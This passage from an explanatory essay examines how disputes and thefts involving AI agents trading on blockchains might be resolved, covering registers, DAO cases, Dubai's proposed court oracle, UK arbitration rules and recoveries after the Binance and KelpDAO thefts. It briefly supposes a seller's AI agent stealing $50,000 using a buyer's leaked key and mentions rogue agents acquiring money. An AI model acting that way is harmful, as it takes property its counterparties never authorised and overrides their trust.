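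When owners are insolvent or out of reach, the fallback is thick identity, which penalises the AI through its property. An AI system needs computing power whatever its goals are, and computing power costs money. So the systems that run an A-corp have a reason to guard its assets, avoid lawsuits and share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly go broke and disappear. The argument is based on the economics of ordinary firms, and nobody has tested it on AI agents.

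It also seems weakest where the buyer most needs it, because an A-corp with $50 in its account and one job left has very little to protect. Its owner may have taken the rest out as dividends before the claim arrived, and the buyer would then have to go back to court and argue that the transfer was meant to evade creditors. Even a penalty that perfectly disciplines the AI does not compensate the buyer.

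### Organisations with no legal form

The owner in that example was one identifiable person or firm, but an agent could belong to hundreds of token holders who vote on what it does. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already work this way, with smart contracts carrying out many of their decisions. Chaffer and colleagues note that almost no country gives DAOs legal personality, although Wyoming lets them register as limited liability companies. Tennessee has a similar law, according to Arbel and colleagues. Two American cases suggest how courts treat a DAO that never registered.

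The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 over an unregistered platform for leveraged trading. The founders had run the platform through a company before handing control to the DAO's token holders. Ooki had no office to receive court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The federal court in California accepted this, but also had the CFTC serve the two founders because they were token holders it could identify. The court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued under state law. Nobody appeared in court on the DAO's behalf, and in 2023 the court entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website taken down.

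In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that held them. In November 2024 the judge ruled that he had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. The judge let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly proceed because the complaint alleged that they took a real part in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint lacked such allegations about it. The ruling did not decide whether any of the defendants had to pay.

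Neither case involved AI agents, and neither produced a full trial on who belongs to a DAO. Still, they suggest that people who run an agent together for profit do not escape liability by not forming a legal entity. They may face greater liability, because a partner can lose personal assets, while a shareholder would lose only an investment. Werbach's and Arbel's incentive therefore has some force, because registration would limit a risk that dispersed owners already face.

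But the risk is uneven, because a claimant will go after a well-known investment fund before an anonymous holder of forty tokens. A default judgment against an organisation with no known members may also be hard to collect. Chaffer and colleagues add that some token holders let an AI agent vote for them. If liability depends on taking part in running the organisation, a court would have to decide whether a delegated vote counts as taking part.

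### Objections to registering agents

An owner could get around a register with shell companies, by setting up one A-corp per job, putting $50 in each and abandoning it at the first complaint. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital requirements would make this expensive, and that splitting a business into so many parts would make it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That comparison is useful for firms that want repeat customers, but fraudsters don't want them. For such cases, they want courts to develop rules of owner responsibility aggressively and show little tolerance for abuse of the corporate form.

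The register would also have to contain owners' true names, so an A-corp law would require more disclosure for a data-cleaning agent than the United States currently requires for most of its companies. As Arbel and colleagues note, Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from reporting their owners to the federal government.

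True names create a privacy problem, because someone who uses an agent to buy medicine or legal advice may not want strangers to trace the purchase. Arbel and colleagues compare the A-corp's credential to a credit card. The merchant sees that the card is valid, and the bank reveals the holder only under legal process. This is hard to reconcile with their plan to disclose ownership and record changes of owner in public, since a merchant could look the owner up. Hadfield's proposal for frontier models keeps disclosures confidential to the government, and a register of agents could do the same with owners' names. The buyer in the dataset job would then need a court order to find out whom to sue, which is tolerable when $40,000 is at stake but would make no sense for $1,000.

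Sgantzos and Ferrara say their design complies with European data protection law. It separates the agent's permanent record from the operator's personal data and relies in part on crypto-shredding, which means destroying the key to encrypted data so nobody can read it again. If the key is destroyed before the buyer makes a claim, the buyer can't reach the principal unless somebody has a duty to keep another copy.

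A duty to check would also shut out some agents, such as a hobbyist's or one from a country with no register, even if they are honest. Arbel and colleagues answer that people who act for themselves would face no new checks, and that a lighter version could cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care. They do not think a voluntary scheme would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check, and some buyers would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They therefore suggest making a business that fails to check jointly liable for the harm. This would probably lead cautious businesses to turn away any agent that looked unusual.

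Some exclusion of agents from the financial system is intentional. An AI Frontiers article drawing on a workshop that Hadfield co-hosted in August 2026 discusses restricting what agents can do there, so that a rogue agent cannot acquire large amounts of money.

A national register also applies only within its own country, and an agent can deal with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's A-corps, as they already do with ordinary companies, and that in the meantime rules in the large economies will push other countries to follow. Hadfield similarly argues that foreign developers would have to register their models to sell them in a country that requires registration. Both answers depend on sellers wanting access to a regulated market. Two unregistered agents that pay each other on a public blockchain may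 have no counterparty with a duty to check registration. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the limits of their scheme.

A register also cannot make a foreign court enforce a judgment. If the seller's company is properly registered in a country whose courts will not enforce the buyer's judgment, and it has no assets anywhere else, the buyer will probably recover only the $1,000 in escrow, even though it knows which company owes it $40,000.

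## How can a court's or arbitrator's ruling be carried out on-chain when the parties agreed to it beforehand?

A court can rule that the $1,000 in escrow belongs to the buyer, but the escrow contract will keep holding the money until someone with the right key relays the ruling to it.

A court can order a party to carry out its ruling on-chain. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own English-language, common-law courts, expressly gives its judges this power. According to Al Arabiya's *Dubai's Digital Economy Court* (2023), they can order a party "to operate, modify, sign or cancel any digital asset" using whatever keys or passwords that party has. Such an order works if the party fears the penalties for disobeying a court, but it does little if the party has disappeared and nothing if the party has lost the key.

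Alternatively, before trading, the parties can write the contract so that the court's signature moves the money without the loser's cooperation.

### The Dispute Resolution Oracle

On 9 November 2026 the DIFC Courts published a white paper, *The Dispute Resolution Oracle: Foundations of a Decentralised Jurisdiction*, proposing a standard way to do this. No live system exists. WAM, the Emirates' state news agency, describes the framework as a proposal for development and testing, and The National reports that Dubai will not introduce it immediately. The Paypers (2026), a payments news service, outlines the procedure. For the dataset job, it would run roughly as follows.

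The two firms name a forum when they create the escrow, and attach that choice to the contract. They could pick the DIFC Courts or another qualified body. The proposal includes a public register of courts, arbitral tribunals, mediators and experts, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *DIFC Courts Proposes Global Framework for Resolving Digital Asset Disputes*. Firms with no connection to the DIFC can already choose its courts, but they need a written agreement that is "specific, clear and express", as HCR Law's *The DIFC Courts* (2026) explains. A line of code containing the court's blockchain address might not satisfy that, so the firms would be wise to write the choice in prose as well. Opting in accounted for 243 of the 810 cases the courts received in the first half of 2026.

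When the buyer objects, the system logs the dispute and freezes the $1,000. It can't freeze anything else, so the seller's agent keeps its earnings from other jobs. The forum reviews the case early and may require the buyer to post a bond. A freeze hurts the seller even if the seller wins, and without these protections a buyer could tie up a small seller's money with groundless complaints.

A judge then decides the case off-chain and gives reasons. A $1,000 claim would probably go to the DIFC's Small Claims Tribunal, which hears claims of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000) and typically resolves them in four to six weeks, according to HCR Law. Whether the loser can appeal depends on the route the firms chose at the start.

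The court translates its ruling into an instruction in a fixed, machine-readable format. Under the DIFC's model, more than one judicial officer has to approve the instruction, each with a separate signing key, so one stolen key isn't enough to empty the escrow. The oracle then delivers the instruction to the contract, which releases the funds.

A smart contract can carry out only the kinds of orders its programmers foresaw, which limits what a judge can usefully order. For example, a judge could order the seller to redo the work within a week for 80% of the price, but the contract could carry that out only if it was written to handle partial payments and second deadlines. ERC-8183, the draft standard for agent jobs, lets the evaluator only complete or reject a job, so even splitting the price would take extra code. The judge can still order the firms themselves to do what the contract can't,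 but the buyer would then have to rely on ordinary enforcement.

A judge may also retire or lose their keys while an escrow is still open, so somebody needs the power to replace the keys that a contract recognises. Whoever keeps the register of qualified forums may have a similar power. An attacker who added a false court to the register could try to approve payments from every contract that relied on it, so the register would need at least as much protection as the judges' keys.

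The DIFC Courts plan five phases: concept validation and international dialogue, pilots on a test network, a production launch, integration with regulators and institutions, and expansion abroad. They say that no asset of real value will enter the system until they have tested the whole process. The courts have some of the legal groundwork. The DIFC's Digital Assets Law of 2024 treats digital assets as a form of property and describes how a person may control them (DLA Piper, 2025).

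### Why the asset has to stay in the contract

The oracle would cover only assets that stay inside a defined application, under controls that the parties accepted from the start. The court can freeze the $1,000 while it is in escrow because the contract's code can block withdrawals. Once the contract has paid the seller, the money is in an ordinary wallet with no such control. The network moves it whenever the wallet's own key signs, and signatures from several Dubai judges cannot stop the transfer.

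Most of the white paper's examples therefore involve assets that stay in one place for a while, such as performance bonds, pledged shares and escrows for property sold as digital tokens. The white paper also considers a longer-term prospect, AI agents that operate wallets and sign transactions under delegated authority, but the same restriction applies to them. Other firms might trust an agent more if its owner gave it a wallet that holds $5,000 and recognises the DIFC Courts, but an owner who planned to cheat would use a different wallet.

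Parties can get much the same result with a custodian, a company that holds the keys for them and follows court orders. The DIFC Courts already let outside providers do some specialised tasks in disputes, including safeguarding assets. A custodian can handle the order to redo the work for 80% of the price, because its staff can read and understand it. But the parties have to trust the custodian and pay its fees.

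If the money has already left, the buyer has only an ordinary judgment, whose value depends on where the seller keeps its assets. Mondaq's *Dubai Confirms The Allocation Of Jurisdiction Over The Recognition And Enforcement* describes a 2026 decision by the tribunal that settles conflicts between the DIFC Courts and Dubai's other courts. The winner of a Singapore arbitration had asked the DIFC Courts to enforce its award. The tribunal held that the DIFC Courts may recognise a foreign award even if the dispute has no link to the DIFC, but may execute it only against assets or entities there. Mondaq's *DIFC Courts Legal Update* (2026) reports that in August the same tribunal ruled that the DIFC Courts could not question a debtor about assets outside the DIFC that Dubai's other courts were already pursuing.

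A smart contract works the same way wherever the parties are, which is probably part of its appeal to a court with such a small territory. It is unclear, however, whether money in a contract on a worldwide network counts as an asset in the Centre. The parties' prior consent strengthens the court's argument, but a losing party with enough at stake will probably contest the point.

### Arbitrators with their own keys

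In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the ruling is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment. More than 165 countries have signed the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Digital Dispute Resolution Rules* (2021) apply arbitration to smart contracts, and parties can use them without waiting for an oracle network.

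The two firms adopt the rules by including one sentence in their contract or its code: "Any dispute shall be resolved in accordance with UKJT Digital Dispute Resolution Rules". The buyer starts a case by sending a notice of claim, and the seller has three days to respond. The Society for Computers and Law, a charity, appoints the arbitrators, who try to decide within 30 days. They can work from documents alone, and neither side has a right to an oral hearing.

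Rule 11 of the UK rules lets the tribunal operate, modify, sign or cancel any digital asset relevant to the dispute, using any key "available to it". The DIFC rule has almost the same wording, but as Al Arabiya describes it, the judge orders a party to act, whereas the UK tribunal may also act itself.

The clause permits the arbitrators to use a key but can't provide one. The escrow's programmer has to give the tribunal a signing role in advance, before a dispute arises and anyone knows who the arbitrators are. One solution is a contract that accepts whichever keys the appointing body names, but that body would then hold something close to an admin key over every escrow that used the rules. This would be a large responsibility for the Society, whose role is to appoint arbitrators and publish anonymised decisions.

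The rules also make the outcome of an "automatic dispute resolution process" legally binding, and the definition includes a decision by an AI agent. Two firms could therefore agree to let an AI evaluator judge the dataset, and its answer would bind them. The official guidance suggests that arbitrators could still hear a complaint that the automatic process had not worked as intended. Such a complaint is hard to distinguish from an appeal on the merits, because if the AI evaluator misreads "remove the duplicates", the losing firm could call the mistake a malfunction.

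The firms could also ask an expert a narrow question, such as whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same customer. This may be cheaper than full arbitration, but the New York Convention doesn't cover expert determinations, so a buyer that might have to collect abroad is safer with an arbitral award.

A party can prove its identity to the tribunal alone and remain anonymous to the other side if the contract allows this or the parties agree. The tribunal may reveal the name if necessary to enforce the award, among other reasons. This would partly answer the privacy objection to registering the owners of agents, since a merchant would learn an owner's name only when it needed to.

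The rules exclude appeals on points of law, but English law still lets the loser challenge an award for lack of jurisdiction or serious irregularity, normally within 28 days. The tribunal may use its keys "at any time", so it could move the money before the loser files a challenge. Another practical problem is that neither the Society nor the tribunal has to act until somebody has arranged their fees, which could easily exceed $1,000 for a specialist arbitrator.

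### Proving what the agents agreed

An arbitrator also needs evidence that the parties agreed to arbitrate. Clifford Chance's *Arbitration for Cryptoasset and Smart Contract Disputes* (2022) points out that an arbitration agreement is itself a contract, so it must meet the normal rules for forming one, which is difficult when nobody signed a paper document. Many smart contracts come with a conventional written agreement, called a "wrapper". Two agents that meet for the first time and close a deal in seconds may have no wrapper, or may each hold a different one.

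The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard launched in June 2026, is meant to solve this problem. The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* lists the AAA and the company Integra Ledger as its stewards, and Google, IBM and Circle among its founding contributors. Under *The Standard*, the protocol's pre-launch draft from May, a business publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The only required entry is a link to its terms. Optional entries in the protocol's *Level 4* can name the dispute procedure and the jurisdiction, and give a hash of the exact arbitration clause.

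In the dataset job, the buyer's agent would download the seller's terms, hash them, and compare the result with the hash quoted for the deal. If they matched, the agent would pay and include the hash in the payment record. If the seller later produced terms that sent all disputes to arbitrators in its home town, the buyer could hash its own copy to show which version the payment referred to.

The hash provides this protection, but it is optional. A business that publishes only the link can change the document behind it. Agents may also reuse a saved copy of the small file for up to 24 hours, so they could follow an outdated link to terms that no longer apply. A buyer that cares which forum hears a dispute should insist on the hash.

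The AAA acknowledges that the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable. The protocol proves what the terms were, but it can't delay or block a payment. The draft suggests escrow for high-value deals. It suggests checking the delivery before or around the time of payment for large numbers of small deals, where a dispute would cost more than it could recover. The AAA earns its income from arbitration, so it benefits from a standard that has a place for arbitration clauses, although any provider's clause can be used there.

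A draft on the website of the IETF (2025), the internet's main technical standards body, covers a later stage, in which agents would file claims with a dispute service. The service would keep a verifiable record of each step and issue signed awards in two formats. People can submit such drafts without the IETF's endorsement, so this one is evidence of little more than interest.

### The Kleros award in Mexico

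A Mexican case shows the reverse, in which a court enforces a decision made through a blockchain. A landlord and a tenant had agreed to arbitrate disputes over their lease and to have the arbitrator put the case to Kleros, an online service whose jurors vote through a blockchain. The jurors sided with the landlord, the arbitrator adopted their decision in a conventional award, and a Mexican court enforced the award in 2021.

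Because the court had an arbitrator's award, which courts handle routinely, it didn't have to decide whether a vote on a blockchain has legal force. It could also order remedies that no smart contract can carry out, such as removing a tenant from a flat. The same route would suit a claim for the $40,000 that the buyer in the dataset dispute owes its own clients, because an award could be enforced against the seller's bank account as well as the escrow.

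The arbitrator's role is the weak point, because arbitrators normally have to decide for themselves and a loser could object that this one handed the decision to anonymous strangers. The landlord had a good answer, since both sides had agreed to the procedure. But a single enforcement order doesn't show how courts elsewhere would rule, especially if the loser claimed to have had no fair chance to present its case, which is a ground for refusing enforcement under the New York Convention.

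### Authentic orders and effective orders

In October 2026 the DIFC Courts began issuing a blockchain credential with each order and hearing record, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai court orders can now be verified anywhere in the world* (2026). The courts keep the document off the chain and link a hash of it to a non-transferable token on Avalanche, a public blockchain. A foreign bank that receives an order can first check whether it is genuine by comparing its copy with the token.

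This system is in use, unlike the Dispute Resolution Oracle, but it does much less. The credential shows where a document came from and that nobody has changed it, but a recipient in another country still has to establish its legal status there. A bank in São Paulo could confirm within seconds that an order was genuine but have no duty to follow it. The bank also couldn't tell from a valid hash that an appeal court had since overturned the order, unless the DIFC Courts had marked the credential to say so.

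Progress has been slow even on authentication. The DIFC Courts (2018) announced a partnership with Smart Dubai to explore how a blockchain could help verify judgments for enforcement abroad, but left building dispute resolution into the blockchain itself to future research. The credentials were introduced eight years later, and the white paper on enforcement followed within a month.

China's internet courts, the first of which opened in Hangzhou in 2017, use blockchains mainly for evidence. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2021, if data on a blockchain passes a technical check, a judge may presume that nobody altered it after it was stored there. If a party disputes whether the data was true before then, the judge must examine that separately.

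The DIFC's plan to require several officers' keys for enforcement is sensible because a smart contract can't check a suspicious order with the court, as a bank clerk could by telephone. A single credential is enough for a document that somebody will read, because that person can question it.

### Can an agent choose a court for its principal?

All these routes depend on prior consent, and in an agent society the party that clicks "accept" will often be a program.

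In American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The AAA cites this act and a 2024 United Nations model law that extends the principle to cross-border trade. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1* treats an agent that finds the terms and proceeds with the deal as having given affirmative consent, but this passage is advisory and part of a private standard, so a court need not accept it. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* lists what a court would still want to know, including which terms the principal agreed to, how and when acceptance happened, and how much of the deal was left to the agent's discretion.

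A valid sale doesn't prove that the principal authorised every clause. Suppose a manager tells an agent to get a dataset cleaned for no more than $1,000, and the agent accepts terms that require arbitration in another country. The seller can argue that such clauses are normal in purchases and that it couldn't see the manager's instructions. The manager can reply that permission to spend $1,000 doesn't include permission to give up the right to go to court.

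Some legal systems favour the manager. The United Arab Emirates' federal arbitration law, which applies in Dubai outside the DIFC, treats an arbitration agreement as void unless it was made by a natural person with legal capacity or an authorised representative of a company. An AI agent is neither, so the seller would have to argue that the buyer's firm made the agreement itself and used the agent as a tool, like an online form. That argument is plausible when a person set the agent's limits in detail, but weaker when the agent chose the seller, the price and the terms.

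If the manager denies that the agent had authority to choose the forum, the escrow will send that objection to the forum the agent chose. Arbitrators can usually rule on their own jurisdiction, and although a court can review that ruling later, the contract may already have paid out by then.

In *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) raises as an open question what happens when no one can explain on whose authority an agent agreed, or under which jurisdiction. The article introduces a paper by David Hoffman and the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack.

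Firms can avoid most of the trouble with better paperwork. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to define the agent's authority precisely, keep a retrievable record of what the user reviewed and approved, and add approval steps for riskier transactions. A principal could do the same for forums by approving a short list of arbitration clauses. The Legal Context Protocol can give each clause its own hash, so software outside the agent's control could check the hash against the list and refuse any deal that doesn't match. Firms that trade often could also have a human officer sign one master agreement that names the forum, and let their agents make individual deals under it. That would probably satisfy even the DIFC's requirement of a specific, clear and express choice, but it doesn't help the agents of two strangers who deal only once.

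### Consumers and people who never agreed

A consumer's agent may accept terms the consumer never sees. American courts often enforce arbitration clauses against consumers, but they usually look for reasonable notice and some sign of agreement. Goodwin advises merchants to show the terms to the user before the agent completes the purchase, because a page the agent never displays is weak evidence of notice. Asking the user about every purchase would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, so merchants will be tempted to ask once and rely on that answer for years.

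English law protects consumers more. An arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less, so a consumer in the buyer's position could ignore it and go to court. English courts can also refuse to enforce awards in larger disputes. In *Payward v Chechetkin* (2023), a British customer had lost about £600,000 on the Kraken cryptocurrency exchange, and an arbitrator in California ruled for the exchange. The High Court in London refused to enforce the award because enforcement would be contrary to public policy, including the policy behind British consumer law.

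The court could refuse because the exchange had to ask it for help. Before enforcing a ruling, a judge checks whether the loser really agreed to arbitration, had a fair hearing and has rights that no contract can remove. A smart contract that pays on an arbitrator's signature skips that check. The consumer can still sue to get the money back, but now has to find the other party, pay to start a case and wait. Two companies with lawyers may reasonably give up the check for speed, but skipping it is much harder to defend when the loser is someone whose shopping agent accepted the terms.

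People who never dealt with either party may also have a claim to the asset. The UK rules count anyone who claims to own or control an asset through a digital key as an interested party, which seems designed to cover later buyers of a token. The guidance is more cautious and says that parties must agree to the rules in writing, and that an award binds them and anyone who claims "through or under them". That probably includes a person who buys a token from one of the parties.

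An arbitrator's award doesn't take away the claim of a theft victim who never agreed to arbitrate. Suppose the seller's agent put up a $500 stake with coins its owner had stolen, and the arbitrator awarded the stake to the buyer. The contract will pay the buyer despite the victim's claim. If she learns of the dispute while the stake is frozen, she can ask the forum to hold the payment, although its rules may not give outsiders a right to be heard. Otherwise she has to trace the coins to the buyer and persuade an ordinary court to order their return.

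## What can authorities do when nobody agreed in advance?

Suppose the buyer in the dataset job had left a wallet's secret key among the files it sent, and the seller's agent used the key to take $50,000. No arbitration clause covers the theft, and the money is not in escrow. A court can order the money returned, but the blockchain will keep processing the thief's transfers as long as the signatures are valid. So the court has to find a person or company that can stop the money from moving and has reason to obey the court.

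The cases below don't appear to involve AI agents, but agents use the same wallets, tokens and networks, and they can pass money on faster than people can.

### Five places where an order can take hold

| Who receives the order | What they can do | Who has to cooperate | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | Sign a transfer back, or hand over the key | The principal | Money whose owner nobody can find, or whose key is lost |
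| A custodian or exchange | Block a customer's account, or pay out from it | One company | Coins in wallets that people control themselves |
| A stablecoin issuer | Block an address, or cancel tokens and issue new ones | One company | Coins that have no issuer, such as bitcoin and ether |
| The holder of an admin key | Pause or change one smart contract | Enough keyholders to authorise the change | Anything outside that contract |
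| The network's validators | Refuse the thief's transactions, or adopt software that moves the money | A large share of the network | Money that has left for another network |

The simplest option is to issue an order to the principal, who can face penalties including prison for ignoring it. Agents complicate this because a principal may let an agent generate and keep its own key, which no human ever sees. If a court orders that principal to switch the agent off, the money may become permanently inaccessible, so the court should first order the agent's money to be transferred.

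A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar or another currency. The token is a smart contract with a list of balances, and the issuer usually holds an admin key that can add an address to a blocklist. The contract then rejects any transfer from that address. Some issuers can also cancel the blocked tokens and create new ones for the victim. If the thief kept the buyer's $50,000 in such a stablecoin, the issuer alone could return it if it agreed to.

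On many networks, validators run the computers that add new blocks. If a tenth of them refuse the thief's transactions, the rest will include those transactions a few blocks later. A lasting freeze requires enough validators to reject any block that contains such a transaction. To return the money, they would have to install software that changes the thief's balance without the thief's signature, and any validators who refuse may continue on a separate chain with a different record of who owns what. No court can compel all of them, so in practice both measures depend on persuasion.

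The theft of $6.3 billion in tokens from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 gives some idea of how much each method catches. CNA's *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets* reports that third parties froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Boursorama's *Hack de Binance* reports that the stablecoin issuer Tether froze over $1.5 billion and another issuer, Circle, froze about $823 million. Together, these two freezes make up roughly four-fifths of the $2.85 billion. More unusual interventions caught much less. An emergency council on the Arbitrum network froze about $30.5 million. The team behind Beam, a gaming blockchain, used an old wallet that needs several signatures to destroy 984 million stolen tokens, worth about $3 million, inside the thief's wallet. Together, the Arbitrum and Beam interventions came to about half a percent of the loss.

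The thief also found a way around the stablecoin issuers. According to Boursorama, he had deposited 60 million of Tether's tokens with Aave, an automated lending service, and borrowed nearly $44.6 million in ether against them. He gave up some value to get a coin that no issuer can block. Issuers block whole addresses, and a lending service pools its customers' tokens, so blocking the pool would also have frozen innocent customers' money.

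Most of the freezing happened within hours, before any court was involved. The court of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone that serves as Binance's global hub, issued its orders on 18 November, almost three weeks later. The orders require 18 companies, including Circle, to maintain their freezes. The court said it was not accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Tether was not one of the 18 and was dealing with Binance directly.

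The orders still matter, because a company that freezes money on its own initiative may be unwilling to release it to anyone. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026) reports that some issuers and exchanges need formal legal authority before they release frozen assets. The companies acted quickly because they used their own discretion to freeze the money, and the court then supplied the authority to release it.

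A worldwide freezing order also applies to coins that nobody has the technical means to freeze. Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case* reports that the court let Binance serve legal notices through blockchain transactions, in English, Korean and Chinese, to addresses linked to the theft. The holder of a bitcoin address that receives a notice is told to leave the coins alone but can still spend them.

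Binance's lawyers identified about 26,000 such addresses, and they update the list as the money moves. As Coin Insider notes, an address on the list does not necessarily belong to the thieves. This would be a serious problem in an agent society. If the agent that stole the buyer's $50,000 spent it on five hundred small jobs in one afternoon, the list could include five hundred agents that had done honest work. Their owners would have to persuade each exchange or issuer to release the money, and most would probably give up over a $100 payment.

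### The Oasis recovery

In February 2022 a thief exploited Wormhole, a bridge that moves assets between blockchains. The thief later deposited some of the proceeds in a system developed by Oasis, which makes software for managing crypto assets. On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take "all necessary steps that would result in the retrieval" of the assets, according to an Oasis statement quoted in Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023).

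An order like this specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. The judge didn't need to know which function to call, whereas a judge would under the Dubai proposal for machine-readable instructions. But the company must decide how far to alter its product, and its other users may only learn about the change afterwards.

Oasis used its admin key to take the assets, exploiting a vulnerability in the design of its multi-signature admin access. According to CoinDesk (2023), friendly hackers had recently told the company about the vulnerability, which was previously unknown. Oasis gave the assets to an "authorized third party". Blockworks' analysis of the blockchain suggested that this was Jump Crypto, Wormhole's developer, which declined to comment.

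Web3 Is Going Just Great's *oasis rewrites the rules for jump crypto* describes the change more critically, as an "upgrade" that let Jump remove the funds the thief had deposited. It also says that the thief's decision to use Oasis made the recovery possible. If the funds had been in an ordinary wallet, the court would have had nobody to order except the thief. The case is therefore weak evidence about stolen crypto in general, because the thief had chosen a service with an override.

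In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, Oasis said its access existed only to protect users from attacks. That was probably true when the company built it. But once Oasis could move a user's assets, the court could order it to do so for a purpose it had not planned for, despite its promise about how it would use that power.

### KelpDAO and the creditors who arrived later

In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token backed by ether. The thief kept some of the proceeds on Arbitrum One, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's token holders make its major decisions by vote, but a small Security Council can act without one in an emergency. The council froze 30,766 ether, then worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

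The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (21 April 2026) explains how the council moved stolen ether without the thief's key. An Ethereum contract called the inbox passes messages to Arbitrum One. The council replaced the contract's code with a version that could send a message as though it came from any address. It then sent a message in the thief's name that moved the ether to a holding address, and restored the original code. If any of these three steps had failed, none would have taken effect. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release the ether.

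After the council froze the stolen ether, people with claims against North Korea could try to collect it. A group of families held $877 million in unpaid terrorism judgments against the country, according to COINTURK's *Arbitrum DAO, mahkeme kararıyla 71 milyon dolarlık ETH’yi Aave’ye taşıyacak*. Their lawyers argued that North Korea was behind the theft and that the ether could therefore go toward its debts. The families had no practical way to collect the ether while the thief controlled it, but after the freeze they obtained a restraint through the federal court in New York. A lawyer quoted by ForkLog said Arbitrum could do nothing with the funds until a hearing and had to take part in the case.

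Arbitrum's token holders had already backed a plan to send the ether to Aave, which was organising a recovery for people hurt by the theft. Aave objected that a thief does not own what he steals, and that the link to North Korea rested largely on internet rumours. It also warned that restraints like this would discourage future rescues. The ownership argument seems strong, because if North Korea never owned the ether, its creditors have no better claim to it than it did. But a court has to decide that. The families had good reason to pursue all of the ether, because $71 million would cover less than a tenth of the $877 million in judgments.

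In May Judge Margaret Garnett let the rescue proceed without deciding who owned the ether. She allowed Arbitrum's token holders to vote to transfer it to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, and said that nobody who took part would be violating the restraint. The families kept their claim, and Aave would have to hand over the funds if it lost. If thousands of anonymous token holders had voted for the transfer without her permission, it would have been hard to say who was in contempt.

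The council used the same method again in October after the Binance theft, but this time the proposal to return the money was much more careful about courts. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, Arbitrum would not transfer anything while a court order prohibited it. Binance would keep the assets separate during any legal proceedings and give them up if a court found that they belonged to someone else. It would also pay the legal costs and liabilities of the council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, without a cap or end date, except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct. By 3 December the vote had 160.6 million tokens in favour, above its quorum of 150 million, as CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports.

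The buyer in the dataset case could not offer anyone an unlimited indemnity. A council also seems unlikely to rewrite part of a network over $50,000. Such emergency powers have so far helped large victims of conspicuous thefts, whereas most disputes between agents would be small and ambiguous.

### If a court can use an override, so can a thief

A network has no way to check why somebody signed a transaction. If the Arbitrum Security Council's keys can move a thief's ether to a safe address, they can move anyone's ether to any address, and the instruction looks the same whether the signers are following a court order or acting under threat of violence. Robby Greenfield, who supported the KelpDAO freeze, commented on the council's notice that it had shown it could impersonate any address that uses this route into the network, and that nothing in the mechanism limited the power to recoveries.

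An attacker could steal the keys or bribe the keyholders, or the keyholders could take the funds themselves. A government could order keyholders in its territory to freeze the donations of an exiled newspaper, and the order might be lawful there. Letting token holders decide is not sure protection either, because someone can buy or steal their votes. The Binance thief took 74.56 million of Arbitrum's voting tokens, about half the quorum for the vote on returning them.

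A developer can avoid all this by publishing a contract with no admin key, so that nobody can pause it or change its code. Ordering the developer to stop a payment then achieves nothing, because the developer has no more control over the contract than anyone else. The developer also can't help honest users. If an evaluator on an unchangeable escrow contract loses its key, the $1,000 could stay there forever, and if the code has a flaw, a thief can keep exploiting it until the contract is empty. The developer can publish a corrected version, but money in the old one stays at risk until its owners withdraw it, if the code lets them.

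Authorities can also act against a contract that nobody can alter. A court can order the company that runs the contract's website to take the site down, or order exchanges to refuse money from the contract. If the contract holds a stablecoin, the issuer can block the contract's address. This affects only one job if each job has its own escrow address, but if ten thousand jobs share an address, a block aimed at one dishonest seller would freeze all of them. An agent's principal may therefore want to know who can freeze the token as well as who can change the escrow contract, since either can stop a payment.

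### Ways to limit the keyholders

The most common precaution is to divide the power among several keyholders. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year. Requiring three keys out of five, instead of a single admin key, cuts the chance that a thief gains control of the contract from 5% to about 0.12%, if the thefts are independent. They aren't independent if the keyholders are five employees of one company who use the same wallet software, because one attack may get all five keys. Extra keys also don't correct a mistake in the contract that checks them. Oasis's admin access required several signatures, but its design had a vulnerability that outsiders found before the company did.

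A delay between a decision and its effect gives users time to withdraw their money if the keyholders turn dishonest, but it also gives a thief time to move stolen money. In the KelpDAO case, two weeks' public notice would have made the freeze useless. Arbitrum's arrangement is a reasonable compromise because the council can secure money at once, but only the slower governance process can release it. Binance expected about 18 days between the end of the vote and the transfer.

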